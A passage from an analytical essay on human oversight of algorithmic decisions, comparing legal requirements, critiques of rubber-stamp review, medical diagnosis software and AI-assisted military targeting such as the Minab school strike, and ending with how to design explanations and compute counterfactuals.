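| GDPR, Article 22 | Some part in the decision, since the restriction covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing |
| Guidance from two European data protection bodies | Weighing the recommendation together with all other available information, and not agreeing with it too routinely |
| Canada's rules for federal agencies | Intervening during the process and making the final decision, if the system is high-risk |
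| Washington State's law on facial recognition | "Meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions |
| AI Act, Article 14 | The ability to understand the system's capacities and limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Competence, training, authority and support |

Article 22 of the GDPR requires the least of the person checking. Green objects that a company could avoid the article by having an employee approve every output without looking at it. The SCHUFA judgment has since made avoiding it harder for banks that rely on credit scores.

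The guidance's test for rubber-stamping is how often the reviewer disagrees with the software, which is a poor measure. If a bank's software is right in 98 of 100 cases, a perfect reviewer would overrule it twice. A lazy reviewer who rejected a fifth of its outputs at random would look far more independent but make the decisions much worse.

The AI Act's high-risk rules, which the EU has postponed, come closest to the four conditions. Article 14 requires the company that provides the system to make effective oversight possible, while Article 26 puts duties on the organisation that uses it. The powers to disregard an output and stop the system correspond to causal power, and understanding the system's limits is part of epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues find little about intentions in the Act, since laws mainly regulate what people do, but they expect its penalties to encourage good conduct.

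They also notice that Article 14 mentions the system's output but not its input, such as the debt figure that a loan clerk may need to correct. The list in Article 14 also omits time, although "support" in Article 26 arguably includes it. Green cites evidence that automation bias persists even when people are explicitly instructed to verify the machine's output, so the requirement to stay aware of the bias is weaker than it sounds.

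None of the texts in the table specifies how many errors a reviewer must catch. Sterz and colleagues expect that courts will have to decide what "effective" means under Article 14, and that technical standards will guide the decision but not settle it. Until then, a bank can show that its clerk attended a course and has an override button, which is much easier than showing that she uses the button well.

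### Green's charge

Green thinks such rules do harm. He argues that research mostly shows people are bad at the job the rules give them, so the rules make faulty algorithms look safe. An agency can introduce a system it would never allow to decide alone, and answer any criticism by pointing to the human who has the final say. When Austria's employment service began using an algorithm to help decide what support job seekers should get, it praised the algorithm as objective and precise. After criticism, it called the result only a second opinion that a human had to review.

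Some of his evidence concerns American judges, who have every formal qualification for the task, including legal training, full authority and a personal duty to decide. In several places where judges received risk scores for defendants awaiting trial, they often overrode recommendations to release people, which raised detention rates. They were also frequently harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Some of the extra detentions may have been justified, since the scores leave out things a judge has to consider. The racial difference is harder to defend, and it suggests that authority to overrule can introduce unfairness as well as correct it.

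Green also finds a contradiction in the reasoning behind some oversight rules. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, when sentencing. It upheld one man's sentence on the grounds that the judge would have imposed the same one without the program. If a score may never change a sentence, judges have no reason to see it, but if it may, the court needed to know whether it was accurate and fair. Green's argument resembles the first half of Baum and colleagues' dilemma about Herbert, and it too overlooks the value of a second opinion, though a court would still have to establish that the second opinion was reliable.

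Green's second complaint is about blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because facial recognition software had wrongly matched him to a suspect. The three companies behind the system blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Yet the chief had admitted that the software was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they chose to use such a system. How much blame the detective deserves depends partly on whether anyone had told the detective the error rate, which would have shown that a match was almost worthless as evidence.

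Green wants to replace these rules with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to justify its use in writing and provide evidence that the people meant to check the algorithm can do so. The public would then have to review and approve the plan. If decisions need a lot of individual judgment and the algorithm is unreliable, people should decide without it. If decisions need little judgment and the algorithm has passed rigorous tests, it could make most of them alone.

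### The moral crumple zone

The Detroit officers were in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control absorbs the blame for an accident, which protects the reputation of the technology and the people behind it.

Elish's main example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Operators misread the situation and shut off pumps that would have cooled the reactor. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level they needed to know, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. A filter had also been clogging for weeks, and managers had chosen not to shut the reactor down to fix it. Within two weeks the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". Elish agrees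 that the operators' actions made the accident worse, but she objects that the coverage treated those actions as the full explanation, when designers, managers and regulators had created the conditions for them.

Sometimes the manufacturer takes the blame instead of the operator, as happened with the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. A software error made the screen show that the machine had not delivered a dose when it had, so technicians gave another. Elish points out that months of inquiries had already established the fault by the time the accidents became public, and that the technicians could not have known about it except from patients who felt pain.

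The technicians escaped blame partly because their screen had shown them nothing useful, whereas the operators at Three Mile Island had plenty of readings that they might have interpreted better. An explanation can therefore make someone much easier to blame while giving them hardly any more control. Suppose the officer with 200 buildings receives an explanation for each one, and the fourteenth line of one explanation mentions a clinic on the ground floor. She approves the strike without reading that far. Afterwards her commander can show that the information was on her screen.

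She may blame herself too. In the drone experiment, participants could not have prevented the final crash, but those with several actions to choose from felt more responsible for it than those with only one. Elish warns that people who believe they are at fault may not use their legal rights.

Her argument is based on a few famous accidents and concerns public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States. It does not show how often operators lose court cases or their jobs for failures they could not have prevented.

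### The case for keeping the reviewer

Defenders of human oversight can accept much of this. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before anyone has said clearly what makes it effective, and against writing it into law without specifying this. They point to cases in which people caught a machine's errors, including one in Allegheny County, where an evaluation found that child welfare staff had overridden many erroneous scores. Green also mentions this result, as an exception to the general pattern.

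Better-designed tasks might produce more such exceptions. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. If the set has only one answer, that answer stands. If it has more, a person picks from them. On some tasks, people restricted to the set were more accurate than people who could choose any answer. This method directs people's attention to the uncertain cases, but nobody checks the cases with a single answer, even when that answer is wrong. Green also accepts that oversight can improve, for example when people have to reach a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. But he doubts that design and training can fully solve the problem, since organisations buy these systems because they outperform the people who then have to check them.

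The four conditions also provide an answer to Elish. If moral responsibility requires causal power, knowledge and self-control, an organisation that wants to blame an operator should have to show that she had all three. The commander would have to show that the officer had time to read the explanation that mentioned the clinic and was free to send the rest of the list back. Producing the explanation would not be enough.

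Green also argues that even a perfect reviewer would only make an unjust system run more smoothly. He thinks police should not use facial recognition, however well officers check the matches. This is an objection to particular uses of algorithms, and it leaves open whether oversight is worthwhile where the use itself is acceptable, as with tumour software. The decision about whether police should have a system at all belongs to the people who run the department and to the public, not to the officer who checks a match.

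The two sides are closer on acceptable uses than they seem. Green would permit human oversight if an agency first proved that the oversight worked, and the four conditions suggest what the agency would have to test. Suppose an army tests its officers on past nominations, and they catch most of the wrong ones at 24 buildings a shift but hardly any at 200. The army would then have to shorten the list or assign more officers, because neither expertise nor a better explanation can make up for too little time.

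## Medical diagnosis and military targeting compared

Researchers have tested explanations mainly on doctors, so any judgment about whether an explanation would help a targeting officer has to be based largely on medical results. How far those results apply depends on what happens before and after the doctor or officer looks at the screen.

### From a brain scan to an operation

Suppose a woman with persistent headaches has a brain scan. Software gives the scan a high score for "tumour" and shades a region of the left temporal lobe. A radiologist examines the region and reports a probable tumour. A neurosurgeon reads the report and the patient's history and recommends a biopsy. A pathologist finds cancer in the tissue sample, the surgeon proposes an operation, and the patient accepts.

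If the software had raised a false alarm, four people could have stopped it from leading to surgery. The radiologist might have recognised a scar, the surgeon might have learned of an earlier operation, the pathologist might have found healthy tissue, and the patient might have refused. An explanation of the software's output mainly helps the radiologist. The pathologist relies on separate evidence, a tissue slide that a software fault cannot change. If the software raises a false alarm for 5 in 100 healthy people, and pathologists wrongly confirm 2 in 100 of those alarms, both will be wrong about only 1 healthy person in 1,000.

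These checks offer much less protection against a missed tumour. If the software gives a low score and the radiologist agrees, the case never reaches a surgeon or a pathologist. The mistake will probably go unnoticed until the patient's headaches get worse.

The information a doctor receives also varies between programs. *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence?* compares four of them. The cardiac-arrest software gives only an alert. A program for diagnosing Alzheimer's disease adds an estimate from LIME of which brain regions mattered. One for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in adults gives reasons based partly on a model of medical knowledge, and the last simulates moral decisions by linking medical facts to ethical concepts. The study concludes that the importance of an explanation varies considerably with the tool and the setting, and that there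 is little evidence about the effects of explanations.

The Alzheimer's case shows how little one explanation may reveal about the disease. Its developers used three networks, each more than 82 per cent accurate on the test scans. LIME highlighted some of the same brain regions for all three, but also different ones for each. All three explanations could be correct, because networks can reach the same answer in different ways. But a doctor who saw only one could easily assume it showed which regions the disease affects, when at best it shows what one network responded to.

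Under the US 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, some decision support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if health professionals can independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they do not have to rely primarily on the software. Guidance issued by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2022 on how to meet this condition recommended, among other things, describing the data behind the software and telling the doctor when a patient's data are missing or look corrupted. A January 2026 revision was more lenient in places, for instance towards software that gives a single recommendation, but the condition itself is set by the statute.

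Software that analyses medical images cannot use this exemption, so the developer of the tumour software has to satisfy the FDA's rules for devices, however good the explanations are. The law is therefore close to Robbins's view for programs that work from a patient's notes, but closer to London's for programs that analyse scans.

European rules also apply after the software is sold. Parchmann, Orzechowski and colleagues (2026), in *The ethical and regulatory framework of medical artificial intelligence*, reviewed the rules for image-based diagnosis and found that the EU requires a clinical evaluation, monitoring once the product is on the market, and traceability throughout its life. The EU recommends, but does not require, that outsiders be able to audit the system. At the international level, they found almost only recommendations.

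### From a database entry to a missile

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit a primary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), which carries Bloomberg's account of an unpublished Pentagon investigation. Military Times, citing UN and Iranian officials, reports at least 168 dead. The school stood on land that had once been part of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces.

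The site entered the target list through the Maven Smart System, software from the American company Palantir that combines more than 150 data sources to help staff find, rank and assign targets. Military Times reports that Maven used Anthropic's language model Claude to rank targets by importance and draft a legal justification for each strike. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) states that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran.

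Officials involved in the investigation told Bloomberg that a series of smaller failures led to the strike. The military's targeting database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. An analyst had noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system not connected to that database. Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* adds a New York Times finding that officials relied on satellite pictures about seven years old, which did not show the school. This is puzzling, because commercial pictures showed a wall between the school and the base by 2017, and a football pitch and play markings in 2018. Perhaps the pictures were older than reported, or perhaps nobody looked at them with a school in mind.

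The table follows the site from the database to the missile. The right-hand column is an inference about what could have stopped the strike.

| Stage | What happened | What might have stopped the strike |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence database | The entry for the site stayed the same after the school opened. | Passing on the analyst's note and correcting the entry |
| Maven | Staff fed in the entry with other possible targets, and the site emerged as a recommendation for the first day. | Comparing the entry with newer data |
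| Review of pictures and targets | Officials relied on old satellite pictures. | Ordering a new picture or finding the school's website |
| Civilian harm team | Nobody from the team reviewed the site. | Mapping the civilians in the area |
| Lawyers and commander | The strike stayed on the list. | Asking when anyone had last confirmed the site's use |
| Launch crew | The crew fired two missiles. | Probably very little, if the crew had only coordinates |

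This process has more stages than the hospital's, but at Minab they were less independent. In the hospital, the pathologist examines tissue that the software has never analysed. The later stages at Minab seem to have relied on the same entry, or on pictures that did not contradict it, and six people who all start from the same wrong record provide little more protection than one.

The civilian harm team might have been an exception, because its work includes finding out which civilians live, work or study near a target. But Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had cut the Pentagon's civilian harm teams by roughly 90 per cent. At Central Command (Centcom), which carried out the attack, the team went from ten people to one. Its reviews had become routine in recent years but were never mandatory, and it is unclear whether a review would have raised doubts about the school.

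People disagree about how far AI was to blame. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Centcom staff relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Military Times reports that former military officials told the news site Semafor that humans were to blame. These accounts are compatible, because the software may have worked as intended while staff relied on it for a check it did not perform.

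Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a similar gap between programmers and commanders, but at Centcom the misunderstanding was about who was checking the data. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for data quality, but that users often come to understand such tools differently from what the contract specifies.

### Seconds per target

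The best-known claim about how long officers spend on a target comes from an April 2024 report on Gaza in the magazine +972. Citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the magazine reported that a system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. According to the report, officers often spent about 20 seconds on a person before authorising a bombing, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said that analysts must independently verify each target.

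Outsiders cannot settle this dispute, but if the report is right, the officers' check could catch only a small part of the errors. It would stop a strike on a woman the system had mistaken for a militant, but it would not distinguish a wrongly identified man from a real fighter. One officer spending 20 seconds on each of the 37,000 names would finish in about 26 eight-hour shifts, compared with more than 1,500 shifts at 20 minutes each.

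In Iran, the United States hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. A day has 86,400 seconds, so this amounts to one target every 86 seconds. If several people share the work, the time for each target grows in proportion to their number:

| Reviewers on duty throughout the 24 hours | Time for each of 1,000 targets |
|---|---|
| 1 | 86 seconds |
| 5 | 7 minutes |
| 14 | 20 minutes |
| 50 | 1 hour 12 minutes |
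| 100 | 2 hours 24 minutes |

Keeping 14 reviewers on duty day and night takes 42 people working eight-hour shifts. If two people have to check each target independently, the times in the table halve.

The 86 seconds is the average time between strikes, not the time anyone spent on the school, since staff choose many targets in advance. If Centcom's civilian harm team had started a week before the war and worked eight hours a day, ten people could have spent about 34 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, while the one person left on the team could have spent just over three minutes on each.

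Maven could have freed time for this sort of check. Staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, and Maven cut much of that work to minutes. However, the Trump administration wanted an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to finalise targets. Michael Kurilla, the retired general who led Centcom before the war, describes a system that could handle more than 1,000 targets every 24 hours, with room for more. Lyngaas notes in a CNN report, *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, that more data also created a need for more people to review and approve the targets. If software doubles the number of targets, an army has to double its reviewers to spend the same time on each one.

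Witnesses made a similar point to Congress on 16 September 2026, testifying that human approval may not be enough to keep people in control of decisions that rely on AI (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A person can approve a strike without having had time to find out what is in the target building.

### Whether an explanation would have revealed the old record

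If the officer who reviewed the Minab site had received a complete and faithful explanation of the recommendation, it might have listed three reasons: the site belonged to the Revolutionary Guard's navy, planners had given that force high priority, and American missiles could reach it. The first was false, but all three are relevant to choosing a military target. An officer who applied Robbins's test by asking whether the reasons fitted the norms of her field would probably have approved them.

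Other forms of explanation would have done no better by themselves. LIME might have given the most weight to the site's classification as a military facility, which would have accurately described the model. A counterfactual might have shown the officer that the software would not have recommended the site if the database had listed it as a school. That would also have been accurate, but she would have had no reason to think the site was a school. These methods explain how an output depends on the input, but they don't check whether the input is correct.

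A written justification could even have made matters worse. If a language model drafts the legal case for a strike from a record that lists the target as a naval facility, the draft will probably describe it as one too. The officer then has two documents that agree, although the second adds no new evidence. The experiments with doctors give some reason to expect that the fluent text would reassure her.

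To find the error, she needed to know about the record itself. She could have asked when someone last confirmed the site's use, what picture they relied on and whether any other database contradicted the entry. The loan applicant with the repaid car loan had the same problem, since the bank's software used her file correctly and the error was in the file.

An explanation of the model might still have helped a little. Maven combines more than 150 sources of data, and nobody can check them all for every target. If the explanation had shown that the recommendation depended almost entirely on one classification, the officer would have known what to check first. To check it, she would have needed the date of the classification, enough time, and permission to hold the strike until a new picture arrived.

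After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers may have missed. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Nobody has published how many anomalies they miss. These functions check the data and do not explain the model, so they are closer to what Centcom staff had wrongly believed they already had.

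Fresh data may not be enough either if software also interprets the pictures. Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI models, gave 14 leading models satellite pictures of Minab from 2024 and 2025 and asked them to mark or rank military targets. One picture showed a playground with children. Claude Opus 5.5 marked the school in 69 per cent of ordinary runs, according to Albeu's *Sistemet e inteligjencës artificiale do të godisnin shkollat, mjekët ndihmës dhe civilët*. Actualno's *Цивилни, линейки и училища са военни цели* reports Anthropic's reply that the test concerned the model's ability to recognise images, not its competence or involvement in real military operations. The model came out months after the February strike, so the result is not evidence about the strike itself. The request may also have encouraged errors, because a model asked to mark targets next to a naval base may treat neighbouring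 buildings as part of the base.

An explanation would be more useful for this second type of error, where the model misreads evidence that an officer can examine herself. If the model reported that it had taken the painted school yard for a parade ground, an officer looking at the picture could see the play markings and object. But if the picture were out of date, she could study both it and the explanation and find nothing wrong.

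### How the two kinds of work differ

The cases differ in more than the age of the data. The table compares a typical diagnosis from a scan with the nomination of a building as a target in a large air campaign.

| | Medical diagnosis | Military targeting |
|---|---|---|
| Time per case | Minutes to read a scan, then often days before treatment | Possibly seconds or minutes during an assault, more for targets planned in advance |
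| Second source | A biopsy, another scan or the patient's own account | Other intelligence, which may repeat the same old entry |
| Later feedback on errors | Common after false alarms, slower after missed disease | Rare, disputed or classified |
| Consent and appeal | The patient can refuse, get a second opinion or complain | None before the strike, and at most a claim afterwards |
| Secrecy | Patient records are private, but hospitals can publish error rates | Armies classify targets, methods and the use of AI |
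| Deliberate deception | Unusual | Normal, since the enemy hides and uses decoys |
| Reversibility | A false diagnosis can be corrected until treatment begins | A nomination can be withdrawn, but a strike cannot |
| Number of cases | Many similar cases over years | Sometimes more than a thousand in a day |
| Who answers for mistakes | The doctor, the hospital or the manufacturer | The commander and the state |

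Both fields have exceptions. Emergency dispatchers have to recognise a cardiac arrest within seconds, while military analysts may watch a fixed bunker for years. A dispatcher's mistake can also harm someone other than the caller, because an ambulance sent to a false alarm is unavailable to another patient.

Parchmann and colleagues warn that existing security measures also cannot fully protect diagnostic systems against people who maliciously alter the data. But tumours are not deliberately disguised to evade the software, as military targets can be. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets on his front because the rest are camouflaged. He thinks it suits large offensives against unconcealed targets, which may include many of Iran's fixed bases.

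Under military law, the commander is responsible for keeping civilian casualties as low as feasible, whatever technology she uses. Karen Gibson, a retired general and former director of intelligence at Centcom, says a commander will ultimately be responsible, "not a machine or a software engineer". But Gary Corn, a former legal adviser to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas that investigators would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and on any AI system behind it. The commander could then have an excuse like Herbert's, since a commander who had good reason to trust the entry did not know that she was attacking a school.

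UN investigators did not accept such an excuse for the United States as a whole. They concluded that it had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target, and that this failure went beyond negligence. They also found reasonable grounds to believe that the Minab strike was a war crime. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* notes that their report is not binding but could support later proceedings in international courts. By September 2026 the United States had not publicly accepted responsibility. The Pentagon said the matter was still under investigation, while officials told Bloomberg that the investigation report had been nearly complete for months.

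### Learning from past strikes

An army may have no way to find out that it hit the wrong people except by investigating the strike, whereas a hospital that delays an inquiry can usually still count its biopsies. In July 2026 CNN reported that the Pentagon had delayed an intelligence review connected with Minab, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. Analysts could use such a review to find other out-of-date entries in the database.

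The army's standard of proof also affects what it learns. US Africa Command looked into reports that 10 to 12 civilians had died near the Somali town of Jamaame in November 2025, and confirmed that it had carried out strikes in the area. UA.News' *AFRICOM did not link civilian deaths near Jamaame to US strikes* reports that the command found the evidence did not make American responsibility more likely than not. The command did not disclose whether it had interviewed victims or witnesses. Its finding may be correct, since ground fighting was taking place at the same time. But suppose that 10 of 100 strikes kill civilians by mistake and the army can confirm only two. It will record an error rate of 2 per cent, and an officer who relies on that figure will trust the target list far too much.

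A 2019 raid in Syria shows how hard it can be to tell whether a machine's output led to an error. American special forces attacked the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. Shabibi (2026) reports in *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, that the attack killed two men. A third, Barakat, lost an arm. He described the three of them as farm labourers on their way home from work. The American military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review.

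If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle. The mistake was to treat the people in it as a threat, which the detection did not establish. An explanation of the detection could have described the vehicle's shape and movement in perfect detail without giving the commander any information about the passengers.

Airwars also compared American strikes in Somalia before and after Maven arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) gives the figures in its summary of the version of the study in The Intercept.

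| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum number of civilians killed | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reports of civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in deaths corresponds to the increase in strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. By this count, the other 19 deaths reflect a higher civilian toll per strike.

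Maven may have had little to do with either change. Shortly before it arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. His administration relaxed a rule that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed, and lower-ranking officers could now approve strikes. The military has not disclosed which strikes used AI, so Airwars could not compare strikes with Maven to strikes without it. The study found no evidence that Maven reduced harm, which weakens claims that it did, but that is not evidence that Maven increased harm.

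The trial with emergency dispatchers avoided this problem by randomly choosing which of them saw an alert. An army could hardly randomize real strikes, but it could compare its strikes with and without AI, which Airwars was unable to do. It could also let outsiders with security clearance check the result.

### What the rules require

The main American policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Pentagon issued the current version in 2023. According to Lyngaas, it was still in effect in May 2026 and leaves open what counts as appropriate. Pentagon guidelines from 2020 use nearly the same phrase for military AI in general. Neither phrase specifies a minimum time per target, a maximum age for satellite images or a share of errors that reviewers must catch.

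The law of armed conflict does not specify these things either. It makes commanders responsible for their decisions but places no explicit limits on where in the process an army may use AI. Hegseth's assurance to the Senate that "humans make decisions" could therefore be true of every strike in Iran, including the one on the school.

The UN talks concern a narrower group of weapons. Human Rights Watch (2026) describes them as systems that select and engage targets based on sensor processing instead of human input. Software that only proposes a target falls outside this definition. Bot Mutiny notes The Intercept's observation that a treaty on these terms would not cover Maven. It also would not cover Lavender if officers approved each bombing. A lawyer could call the Minab strike a human decision, although the people who made it may have understood the target less well than a commander who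 launches an autonomous anti-tank weapon into an empty desert.

In September 2026, the expert group agreed on a text that Human Rights Watch calls a possible basis for negotiations. The November review conference gave the group two more years, but the experts may only recommend a binding treaty and have no mandate to negotiate one. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told reporters that a binding instrument was still possible, Anews reports. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations in the UN General Assembly.

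In diagnosis, the rules apply to a product and its intended use. The tumour software cannot be sold in the EU without a clinical evaluation, and its maker must keep monitoring it afterwards. A comparable rule for Maven would require evidence of how many wrong nominations officers catch at the pace of a real campaign. The directive's phrase about human judgment allows the Pentagon to set such a requirement but does not oblige it to.

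### What carries over from one field to the other

The medical finding that wrong advice misleads trained people probably carries over to officers. They have the same tendency to trust a system that is usually right, and they often have less time to look and less chance of learning about past mistakes. The effect is less certain to be the same size. An officer who expects deception may be more suspicious than a doctor of what she sees, but less suspicious of a database that her own side maintains.

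An independent second source is valuable in both fields. A pathologist's slide protects the patient because it does not depend on the software, and a new satellite picture can protect a school because it does not depend on an old entry. Hospitals keep old records too, and software that relies on a list of past diagnoses could repeat an error that several doctors have copied from one another. Radiologists, like targeting officers, should want to know where such an entry came from.

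London's argument for trusting well-tested software without an explanation transfers less well to targeting. It requires test cases that have known answers and resemble future cases. In Pentagon figures from 2024, Maven recognised objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad conditions such as poor weather. Military Times also reports that an experimental targeting system was right about 25 per cent of the time in real conditions in 2021, while rating its own confidence at 90 per cent. An Air Force general blamed the training data. Even excellent accuracy at recognising vehicles or buildings would not establish whether a particular building is still a naval headquarters.

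The argument works better for weapons like Wood's missile defences, whose crews soon see whether a shot has hit. Officers who nominate buildings as targets rarely get such feedback, so they need to know the grounds for each recommendation more than radiologists do, even though they usually have worse conditions for examining those grounds.

Unlike patients, the people in a building under review as a target cannot consent or correct the record, but an army can look for what they have already made public. The school in Minab had a website and was active on social media, so a reviewer who searched could have found it without secret intelligence. Someone has to do this search on behalf of the people in the building, and the team at Centcom that might have done it had one member left.

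## How to design explanations for different readers

The officer reviewing the Minab site needed the date of a database entry, and the loan applicant with the repaid car loan needed to see the debts in her file. Neither would have found this in a description of how the software worked. Whoever designs an explanation should therefore start from what the reader has to do and choose the method late:

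1. Name the reader.
2. List the actions she can take.
3. Name the error she has to catch.
4. Find out how much time she has.
5. Choose content that would expose that error in that time.
6. Test the explanation on cases with planted errors.

A loan officer who can hold a refusal and phone the applicant is well placed to catch an out-of-date debt. If she has four minutes per file, the bank could show her the debts that changed the decision to a refusal and the date when someone last confirmed each one. To test this explanation, the bank could include ten repaid debts in a batch of 40 refusals, then count how many she finds and how many correct refusals she holds. It would compare both counts with those of officers who see only the refusal. If an officer cannot hold refusals, the bank has to give her that authority before any explanation can help.

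In *Explainability Fact Sheets*, Sokol and Flach (2020) offer a checklist for choosing what an explanation should contain. They want developers to state who a method is for, what readers must already know, whether readers can draw causal conclusions from it, how much it reveals about the training data, and how it has been tested. They also warn that a method can lose its theoretical strengths when implemented in software. A hospital therefore needs test results for the product it is buying, not just for the method.

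### What the main forms show and hide

| Form | What it shows | What it hides | Whom it serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps and feature weights | Which parts of the input moved the score | What the model made of them | Developers looking for irrelevant clues, and experts who can examine the marked region |
| Similar past cases | Earlier cases that resemble this one, with their outcomes | Why they count as similar | Experts who can compare the cases themselves |
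| Counterfactuals | A change in the input that would change the output | Other ways to get the same result, and whether the rule is justified | Affected people who want to correct or change something |
| Stated reasons | Considerations for and against the output, in words | Whether these considerations produced the output | Evaluators with time to check each one |
| Uncertainty and known failure conditions | How often such outputs are wrong, and in what circumstances | Whether this particular output is wrong | Evaluators with little time, patients and managers |
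| Links to source data, with dates | Where a fact came from and when someone last confirmed it | How much the model relied on it | Anyone who can check the record |

How much a reader can learn from similar past cases depends on how those cases are chosen. Suppose the tumour software shows the radiologist three earlier scans that look like the new one, all with confirmed tumours. If the developer programmed it to display only cases that match its own diagnosis, she won't see the six similar scans that turned out to show scars. She would learn much more from seeing the ten most similar cases, whatever their outcome.

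A percentage helps only if the reader knows what it is a percentage of. The hospital that tested its software on 1,000 scans could report that it was right about 95 per cent of them. But a radiologist with a flagged scan in front of her needs to know how often a flag is right. Suppose the test results break down like this:

| Patients | Flagged | Flagged, with a tumour | Not flagged | Not flagged, with a tumour |
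|---|---|---|---|---|
| No earlier brain surgery | 100 | 80 | 860 | 14 |
| Earlier brain surgery | 20 | 6 | 20 | 2 |

Flags were right for 80 per cent of patients without earlier surgery, but for only 30 per cent of those who had had it. The second figure comes from 20 scans, so the true share could plausibly be from 12 to 54 per cent. The radiologist should see the counts as well as the percentages.

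Dates can mislead too. If a clerk corrects a spelling mistake in an old record, many databases will give the record that day's date. The reader needs to know when someone last confirmed the fact, but often nobody has recorded that.

### How to calculate a counterfactual

The method that Wachter and colleagues propose looks for the smallest change to an application that would produce the desired score:

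> min over x′, max over λ: λ (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the applicant's real data, x′ is an altered version, f is the model and y′ is the score she needs. The squared term measures how far the altered application's score is from y′, and d measures how much the altered application differs from the real one. The number λ sets the weight of the squared term. Keeping the model fixed, a computer finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and searches again until the score is close enough to y′.

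Suppose a bank calculates a score as 2 × income − 3 × debt, with both measured in tens of thousands of pounds, and approves loans for scores of 4 or more. An applicant with an income of 5 and a debt of 3 scores 10 − 9 = 1. She could reach 4 by cutting her debt by 1 (10 − 6 = 4) or raising her income by 1.5 (13 − 9 = 4).

Which of the two the search finds depends on how the bank measures distance. If d simply adds up the changes, cutting the debt costs 1 and raising the income costs 1.5, so the search settles on the debt:

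| λ | Debt in the best x′ | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 3.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 2.06 | 3.83 |
| 10 | 2.01 | 3.98 |
| 100 | 2.00 | 4.00 |

At the lowest λ, missing the target counts for so little that the best choice is to change nothing.

Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the amount that item typically varies between people, measured by the median absolute deviation (the median distance from the median). If this is 3 for income and 1 for debt, the income change becomes 1.5 ÷ 3 = 0.5 and the debt change stays at 1. The bank would now advise the applicant to earn £15,000 more instead of paying off £10,000, although neither she nor the model has changed. The bank would do better to give her both options.

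Neither option helps her judge whether 4 is a fair threshold. Suppose the bank's records show that people who score 1 repay their loans as reliably as people who score 4. The threshold would then exclude good customers for no reason, but the applicant would receive the same counterfactual. She also cannot tell from it whether a pound of debt should count for more than a pound of income. Somebody has to examine many borrowers' repayment records to answer that.

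A counterfactual can expose discrimination. Wachter and colleagues trained a small neural network to predict law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They calculated which changes to these inputs would have given each student an average predicted grade. For the Black students in their examples, the changes included changing their race to white, which showed that the prediction depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not show that race made no difference. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to find systematic bias better than explanations of individual decisions do.

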